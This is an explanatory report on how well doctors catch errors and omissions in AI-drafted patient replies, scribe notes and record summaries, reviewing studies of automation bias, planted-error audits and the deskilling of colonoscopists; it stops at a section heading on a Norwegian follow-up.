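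Checking a summary for omissions is slow because it means rereading the record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used notes from 5,000 hospital stays, which contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. At three seconds a sentence, reading the notes from one stay would take nearly half an hour. Checking 20 statements from a summary against the record would take five minutes at 15 seconds each. Checking for omissions also takes more judgement, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out. Nearly two-thirds of the sentences in the notes supported nothing in the summaries that clinicians eventually wrote.

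| Draft | Checking for a false statement | Checking for an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Compare it with the message and the record | Work out what the patient needs, as if there were no draft |
| Visit note | Compare it with memories of the visit | Go back over the visit, from memory or a transcript |
| Record summary | Look up each statement | Know the patient, or reread the record |

### Drafted replies

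Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts had serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

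At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the errors in each of these drafts, and 35% to 45% sent each one unedited. On average, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor fixed all four.

These figures imply that doctors often edited a draft without removing the error. Together they handled 80 faulty drafts and missed the error in about 53. They sent 28 to 36 of those drafts unedited, so they edited the other 17 to 25 but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of checking would have counted those cases as successes.

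Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors in this experiment caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the false statements, although omissions might seem easier to miss. Omissions may have been unusually easy to check for here, because the doctors only had to compare a patient's message with a short draft. The doctor looking after Anna's husband would have hundreds of sentences to search. The result also suggests that doctors can miss a false statement even when it is on the screen.

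The experiment was small and involved no real patients. All the doctors had drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used computer logs to follow 75 healthcare staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. In their ordinary work, staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model. Doctors preferred shorter drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

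The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages never got a reply. Someone may still have read those unsent drafts. Staff handled messages about 7% faster with drafts, saving about 20 seconds on each. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out that gain.

### What Dartmouth measured

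Researchers at Dartmouth College tried to estimate how much editing drafted replies need by analysing 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves, according to the college's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrower claim. It set aside 144,000 of the conversations for training models and tested drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. A language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written and estimated what the clinician would have needed to add and delete, but no doctor edited the drafts.

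Suppose the doctor's own reply has ten sentences and the draft has 20, four of which match. The doctor would need to add six sentences and delete 16. The researchers' score, called edit-F1, is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts:

2 × 4 / (10 + 20) = 27%

The best models scored 25–26%, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing. That reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply, which in the example would take 30 changes instead of 22. A doctor who started with an empty box would only have to write ten sentences. Whether the draft saves time depends on how long it takes to read and how much faster deleting is than writing. The Dartmouth researchers measured neither, and they leave measuring the time doctors actually spend editing to future work.

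A draft can also score low without being bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 24%.

In the study, 36% of clinicians' replies included a question about symptoms, compared with only 2% of replies from three small models used without adaptation. The same models' replies included a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians. Further training raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms to 29%, so the lack of questions is at least partly fixable.

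In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require her to adjust her diet. The doctor replaced this suggestion by asking whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who had only checked the draft for false statements might have sent it.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that staff in real clinics seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

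### Scribes, time and exhaustion

The evidence on scribes is stronger and includes two randomised trials from late 2025. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe for two months.

Doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla's net saving was about 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. DAX, another AI scribe, saved no detectable time.

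In the other trial, by University of Wisconsin researchers, 66 clinicians in two states started using a scribe at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports larger benefits than at UCLA. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the scribe's maker didn't fund the trial.

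| | Nabla (UCLA) | DAX (UCLA) | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits or notes with the scribe | 29.5% | 33.5% | 38%, over the whole trial |
| Time on notes | 9.5% less per note | No significant change | About 22 minutes less a day |
| Work exhaustion, on a five-point scale | 0.23 points lower, possibly by chance | 0.32 points lower | 0.44 points lower, including disengagement |

The UCLA results don't show that Nabla is better than DAX, because the margins of error for the two overlap widely. Doctors used the scribes for only about a third of visits, so the effect of using one at every visit could be larger.

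DAX users reported less exhaustion and a lower task load even though they saved hardly any time. The relief may come from something other than speed, such as not having to type while the patient talks. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a cardiology clinic noticed more eye contact and better listening as soon as they began using a scribe. But the clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some may have reported the relief they expected to feel.

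Other studies mostly report similar results. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers 263 clinicians in six health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. However, the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes the evidence as limited, partly because most studies tested one of two products, and its results are compatible with no reduction in burnout in some settings. *Beyond Time Saved* likewise concludes that scribes probably reduce documentation work, but by amounts that vary between settings.

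### What scribes get wrong

Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an AI scribe assessed 356 of its draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the notes left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. Another 9.3% misused something people had really said, for instance by listing a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

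The doctors judged that 19 of the notes (5.3%) could cause serious harm if nobody corrected them. One left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. Another wrongly stated that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Omissions were more common than inventions but less often dangerous. Seven of 64 omissions were rated as potentially serious, compared with nine of 41 inventions. The scribe wrote 7,545 notes during the pilot, so if the sample was typical, about 400 of them had a potentially serious error. The true number may be higher, because doctors can't report omissions they don't notice.

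Editing records for 960 notes show that the doctors left 14.9% of them unedited. Many of those notes probably needed no edits. But on average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, a gap that seems too large to be explained by differences between the notes alone.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026, rather than rely on doctors' memories. They used AI models to try to refute every suspected error in the notes. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that was not refuted. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%.

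Mistakes about allergies and medication were the most common. One note listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

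The total depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 they saw. But the two also accepted all 13 sampled errors that the AI models had rejected. The AI models may have been too strict, or clinicians asked to check a flag may tend to agree with it. Fox also works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and so has an interest in the subject.

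Clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes in a test by the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note preferred the human notes in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). For a case of back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. However, the clinicians weren't writing between appointments in a busy clinic.

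These studies examined drafts before any doctor had edited them. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the edited notes that go into patients' records. It is therefore unclear how many of these errors doctors catch.

Doctors will surely catch some of these errors. In the Dutch-language cardiology clinic, a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", which anyone who reads the note will notice. A wrongly recorded aspirin allergy is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary line in a medical note. Missing information is harder still to spot, and *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that scribes most often leave out a patient's personal circumstances, symptoms and normal findings. If a note doesn't mention that the doctor checked for a stiff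 neck and found none, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone checked.

### Summaries of the record

Omissions are also the main problem in record summaries. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries by a tool built into Epic's record system. The doctors often praised the summaries, but made 46 comments about missing information and five about made-up information or other errors. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, even though the tool had read a note that mentioned it. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could take in so little text that one doctor received a summary of only two notes. Newer models can take in far more, but that alone wouldn't have prevented the transplant omission.

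In another test, GPT-4 summarised emergency department visits. Lin and colleagues cite the finding that 47% of the summaries had omissions and 42% had invented information. The examples in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* suggest that the test itself caused some of the inventions. Parts of the original notes were blacked out, and in 15 cases the model filled the gaps with guesses. Other errors were more worrying, such as a summary that described a patient as a former smoker when the patient had never smoked but used to drink.

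GPT-4o, a newer model, did better in a Dutch university hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries written by doctors with unedited ones by GPT-4o. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each summary rated the two sets about equally correct but the AI's less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

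Doctors leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, reviewers preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, sometimes because the clinician had omitted something important. Fox and colleagues, in a study of AI checkers, had AI models compare 98 clinician-written visit notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were about seven per note in one collection and 11 in the other.

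Small and colleagues in New York tested how doctors edit summaries in a hurry. Ten junior doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital stay written either by AI or by the patient's own doctors. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the human ones. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions without knowing which was which and rated the AI ones as more complete, unlike the reviewers in the Dutch study. One possible reason is that the New York team had spent six weeks refining its instructions to the model, with completeness as an explicit goal.

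But the edited AI versions also contained more invented facts. The human version had fewer in 26% of comparisons, though usually only slightly fewer, and the AI version had fewer in 9.5%. Three minutes of editing was evidently too little to remove them all, even though the editors had just read the record. Epic has since added links from facts in the draft to the notes they came from. These should make invented facts quicker to find, but they don't show what the draft left out.

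None of these studies followed patients to find out whether an error in a summary harmed them.

### Can software find what is missing?

Hospitals could have a second AI system check each draft, but current checkers are much better at finding false statements than omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one of them. The checkers scored the faulty note lower about 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

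The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the method that caught the most omissions flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had one, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on clinicians' past summaries to identify which sentences in a record usually matter. Their tool lists important sentences that a new AI summary doesn't cover, which takes under 20 seconds and costs at most about 13 cents. They tested it on 25 hospital stays summarised by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two doctors reviewed the tool's top ten suggestions for each stay. At least one of the doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general-purpose language model rated the sentences' importance.

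Before reading a summary, a doctor could also list what to check. For Anna's husband, that might include anticoagulants, insulin, opioids and allergies. The doctor would look for each in his medication and allergy lists, and would find the apixaban within a minute or two. The doctor wouldn't find everything this way, and nobody seems to have tested whether doctors who do this miss fewer omissions.

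### Does a lighter load come from less checking?

Doctors in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Yet 80% agreed that the drafts had reduced their mental workload, 90% found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use. These opinions are poor evidence of safety, because a doctor who doesn't notice an error has no reason to think less of the tool.

The relief could still be genuine, but it has two possible sources. A draft may spare the doctor typing and remembering, which does not harm the patient. It may also spare the doctor some of the thinking that would have caught the ketoacidosis. Both make the work feel easier, so surveys of mental workload can't distinguish between them.

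For scribes, the harmless explanation probably accounts for much of the relief, because the doctor still has to talk to the patient and decide what to do, and mainly hands over the writing. For replies, most of the work is reading the message and deciding what to say, so a lighter load is more of a warning sign. Summaries carry a similar risk, since doctors use them to avoid reading the chart. Kahl and colleagues recommend summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for the chart, but a doctor who is short of time may read only the summary.

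Researchers could separate the two sources by planting errors in drafts and measuring both how tired doctors feel and how many errors they catch. They would also need a comparison group of doctors who write without drafts, because tired doctors also make mistakes when they write from scratch. If the doctors with drafts felt less tired and made no more mistakes overall than the comparison group, it would be hard to object to the tool.

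More checking would use up some or all of the time saved. The UCLA trial's senior author, John Mafi, told UCLA Health that scribes require "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". But a doctor who spent an extra 30 seconds checking the allergies, drugs and plan in each note would use more than the 23 seconds that Nabla saved. The doctor might still prefer this, since checking a note may be less tiring than writing one. A hospital that had bought the scribe to fit in more appointments would have less reason to allow it.

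### From author to editor

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, found that AI scribes reduced the documentation burden but gave clinicians a new duty to review, edit and legally sign machine-written drafts. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which doctors added more text to their notes and spent longer on them with an AI scribe than with a human one.

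A doctor who edits a draft instead of writing their own starts with someone else's decision about what matters. The doctor who asked about pregnancy had to discard the draft's assumption that a drug had caused the nausea. One doctor in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* said that a scribe did a "great job of storytelling" but probably didn't organise information the way a clinician thinks. A doctor who accepts the scribe's version may never work out how they would have organised the information themselves.

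This could matter most for junior doctors, who write many of the summaries in teaching hospitals and may learn from doing so. Mehri and colleagues say the effect on junior doctors' education still needs research. Hospitals could study it by having junior doctors write some summaries and edit AI drafts of others, then asking them about those patients the next day without letting them see the record.

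Suppose the scan of Anna's husband shows a small bleed, his doctors stop the apixaban, and he recovers enough to go home. A junior doctor writing his discharge summary has to explain who should restart the drug and when. If the doctor doesn't know, they'll notice while writing and can ask the cardiologist. An AI draft might contain only "apixaban stopped after fall". Since that is true, a doctor editing the draft could easily leave it as it is, and Anna would take her husband home without knowing whether he should take the drug again.

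## Do doctors notice wrong advice, and does the skill to notice it last?

A doctor who misses an error in an AI draft might have made the same mistake without the draft. To find out whether the software caused the mistake, researchers give some doctors deliberately wrong advice and others correct advice or none. They measure automation bias as the difference in performance between the groups.

The size of that difference depends on the comparison. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly without advice, 85% with sound advice and 60% with wrong advice. A study that compares wrong advice with sound advice would find a loss of 25 points, but ten of those points are the missed benefit of sound advice. Compared with no advice, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points. With these figures, a tool would help overall if it was wrong in fewer than 40% of cases.

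Doctors can also miss a problem because the software raised no alert. If it left a patient's X-ray unmarked, the radiologist might look less closely at a shadow on the lung. To test for this, researchers have to use cases in which the software missed something and see whether doctors miss it too. Experiments that plant false advice don't test for it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust,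 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the tool's suggestions were correct. Experience helped a good deal when a suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those ratings right. A hospital that measured accuracy only when the tool was correct would have missed the benefit of experience.

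The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but it can't show how many patients this harms. The simulated tool was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than tools in clinical use are, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

### Faulty diagnoses from ChatGPT

A language model gives reasons for its suggestions, and wrong reasons can sound convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had learned about this weakness would still be misled. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers.

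Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and the true figure is probably between 8 and 20. The doctors with faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors.

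These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with faulty advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger. But the study had no group without access to AI, so some of the gap may exist because good advice raised the other doctors' scores.

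Doctors also seem poor at spotting false statements in longer text. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for invented statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of these statements, and 13% of them found none.

That result measures how well people check a text, which isn't quite the same as automation bias, because they might miss as many false statements in a colleague's letter. The encounters were also simulated, and senior doctors might do better. More worryingly, the clinicians didn't find a larger share of the false statements when the stakes were higher. The study therefore gives hospitals no evidence that busy doctors will skim routine drafts and save their attention for dangerous ones.

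### Cancers the software didn't mark

Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers looked at the images differently only when the prompts were wrong.

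The overall effect depends on how many cancers the software misses. Let *m* be the share it misses, and let *g* be the number of percentage points by which its marks improve detection of the rest. If readers lose 32 points on the missed cancers, the software still increases the total number found when

*g*(1 − *m*) > 32*m*.

To offset the 32-point loss, the software's marks have to improve detection of the cancers it does catch by more than about 3.6 points if it misses 10% of cancers, and by more than 8 points if it misses 20%. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately chose many cases with software errors. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez also covers, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it, so the gains can outweigh this kind of loss in practice. But the patients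 who lose out are different people from those who benefit, and a radiologist who misses a cancer on an unmarked film gets no signal that anything went wrong.

### A tool that gets steadily worse

In these experiments, the tool's overall reliability stayed fairly steady. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a good tool breaks down. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests. During the experiment, its advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and never in the last ten.

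Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50%, and anyone who realised that the system was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of its advice.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but once the AI's reliability had dropped to 60%, their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones. Because the same people gave both answers moments apart, this is direct evidence that the advice made their answers less accurate.

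Participants also became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Their trust in the system fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question themselves instead of the system. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

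The breakdown was artificial. A clinical tool is unlikely to go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which should have been a further clue. A real fault would probably be subtler and so harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic would know more about the patient than age group, sex and the recording's position on the chest, and some of that extra information might contradict the AI.

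### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that experiments like these show what bad information does to doctors, whatever its source. Sánchez cites a supporting experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributing it sometimes to an AI system and sometimes to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either attribution.

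If they are right, "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name, and it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that no consultant meets. But the risk to the patient is the same whatever the bias is called, and hospitals have practical reasons to worry more about software. A faulty tool can repeat one mistake in every clinic that uses it, well beyond the patients a single colleague advises on. A doctor who doubts a colleague can also ask how sure they are and see whether they hesitate.

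There is also some evidence from real clinics that doctors don't simply copy what AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing the specialist, two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot, which took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the doctor. A classification model did no better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had received these reports from the notes of doctors who hadn't. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content.

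The trial is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and when reviewers compared the reports with the doctors' notes, they found outright disagreement in fewer than 6% of cases, though many of the notes were blank. Doctors therefore had few visible chances to resist a mistake. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis and wrote it up in their own words would also have been hard to detect this way. The doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, so some may not have been influenced simply because they barely read it.

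The experiments also had high error rates. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the cases for one group contained planted errors. If faulty advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points but only one recommendation in 50 is faulty, the average loss is about half a point, and sound advice in the other 49 cases could easily make up for it. Automation bias alone is therefore a weak argument against using an accurate tool, but a much stronger one against relying on the doctor to catch the tool's remaining errors.

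### Training, and forming a view first

Sánchez concludes from the trial in Pakistan that 20 hours of training in AI didn't prevent automation bias. Every doctor in the trial had the training, and untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't support Ashoo's claim that training made no difference. To test that claim, researchers would have to give the training to a random half of the doctors and the same faulty advice to everyone.

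Another common proposal is to make doctors commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It should help if seeing a suggestion stops doctors from thinking for themselves.

Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, and it didn't help them. In the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that forming a view first is harmful. But the participants who formed a view first then abandoned it, which suggests that the problem was deference to the AI more than a failure to think.

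The order also made little difference in another randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*. Clinicians who consulted an AI first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who used it for a second opinion scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted the AI first scored about nine points higher. The AI did well on these cases alone, so clinicians who kept their own first view will often have kept the worse answer. A hospital that makes doctors answer first may therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice, with no proven protection against bad advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, however, that answering first may preserve doctors' diagnostic skills.

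### A traffic light next to the answer

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026 with much the same design as the trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice in three of the cases contained serious planted errors.

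Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. The other was a rating of the advice for that specific case, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

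This approach gives doctors a hint about which answers to doubt, which training can't do. But the hint comes from other AI models, so it works only when they don't share the mistake. Researchers plant an error by altering a correct answer, and another model may spot that fairly easily. When a model makes a mistake by itself, perhaps because the medical literature is misleading or the record lacks a fact, the others may make the same one. The light would then be green, giving the doctor even more reason to accept the wrong answer. The trial should be repeated with errors that models have made on their own.

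If the light proves reliable, the software could also withhold the red answers and have the doctor work up the case from scratch.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature". Neely proposes that organisations insert known errors into the work that people review, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The experiments above show that measuring review with planted errors is feasible, but none of them tested whether doing it routinely makes doctors more careful.

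Judging one doctor would take a lot of planted errors. Suppose a clinic plants one faulty reply a week in a doctor's drafts, and the doctor catches 25 of the 50 in a year. The doctor's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. With 20 doctors, the clinic would have 1,000 planted errors and could estimate the group's rate to within about three points. That is precise enough to decide whether the clinic can rely on review for this kind of message, which is more useful than deciding which doctor to blame. The software would have to stop every planted error from reaching a patient after sign-off, and the clinic would need to tell its doctors about the scheme in advance to keep their goodwill.

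Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors disagree with a tool and auditing how well they do without it, but notes that nobody has yet validated either as a safety measure. A low override rate, like a lightly edited draft, could mean that the tool is usually right or that doctors aren't checking its output carefully. Deliberately planting errors in that output would help to show whether they are still checking.

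### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

These remedies all assume that a doctor who pays attention can recognise a wrong answer. That may stop being true if doctors lose this skill by relying on the tool.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a specialist called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by drawing a box round a suspected growth on the screen.

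Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

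| Colonoscopies | Number | Endoscopist found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The endoscopists found growths in 145 of the 648 patients they examined on days when the AI was off, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They think the endoscopists may have become less motivated and less focused without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a detection tool was running.

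Both rates after the tool arrived, 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, were lower than the rate before it. Someone who looked only at the later period would miss this drop and conclude that AI helps. They also conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, earlier trials that compared days with and without AI exaggerated the tool's benefit.

### What else could explain the fall

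The low detection rate on days with AI also gives reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole fall. A tool that finds extra growths should have brought the rate on those days to at least the old 28.4%. Something else may have lowered detection on days both with and without AI.

Workload is one possible explanation for the lower detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients from the waiting list. Tired or hurried endoscopists find less, with or without AI. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three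 months, and suggests that the endoscopists may only have changed their habits.

The fall in detection rate was also uneven across endoscopists. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the women's patients account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. However, most of the endoscopists with enough procedures to compare got worse, and only four got better.

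It is also unclear whether the fall harmed anyone. The endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at the same rate in both periods, about six per 100 colonoscopies. They found six cancers before the AI arrived and eight on AI-off days afterwards.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, accept that behaviour changed but describe the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on something else, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish data can't show whether the endoscopists used their attention well, partly because the researchers didn't know how long each had spent inspecting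 the bowel. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

### The Norwegian follow-up

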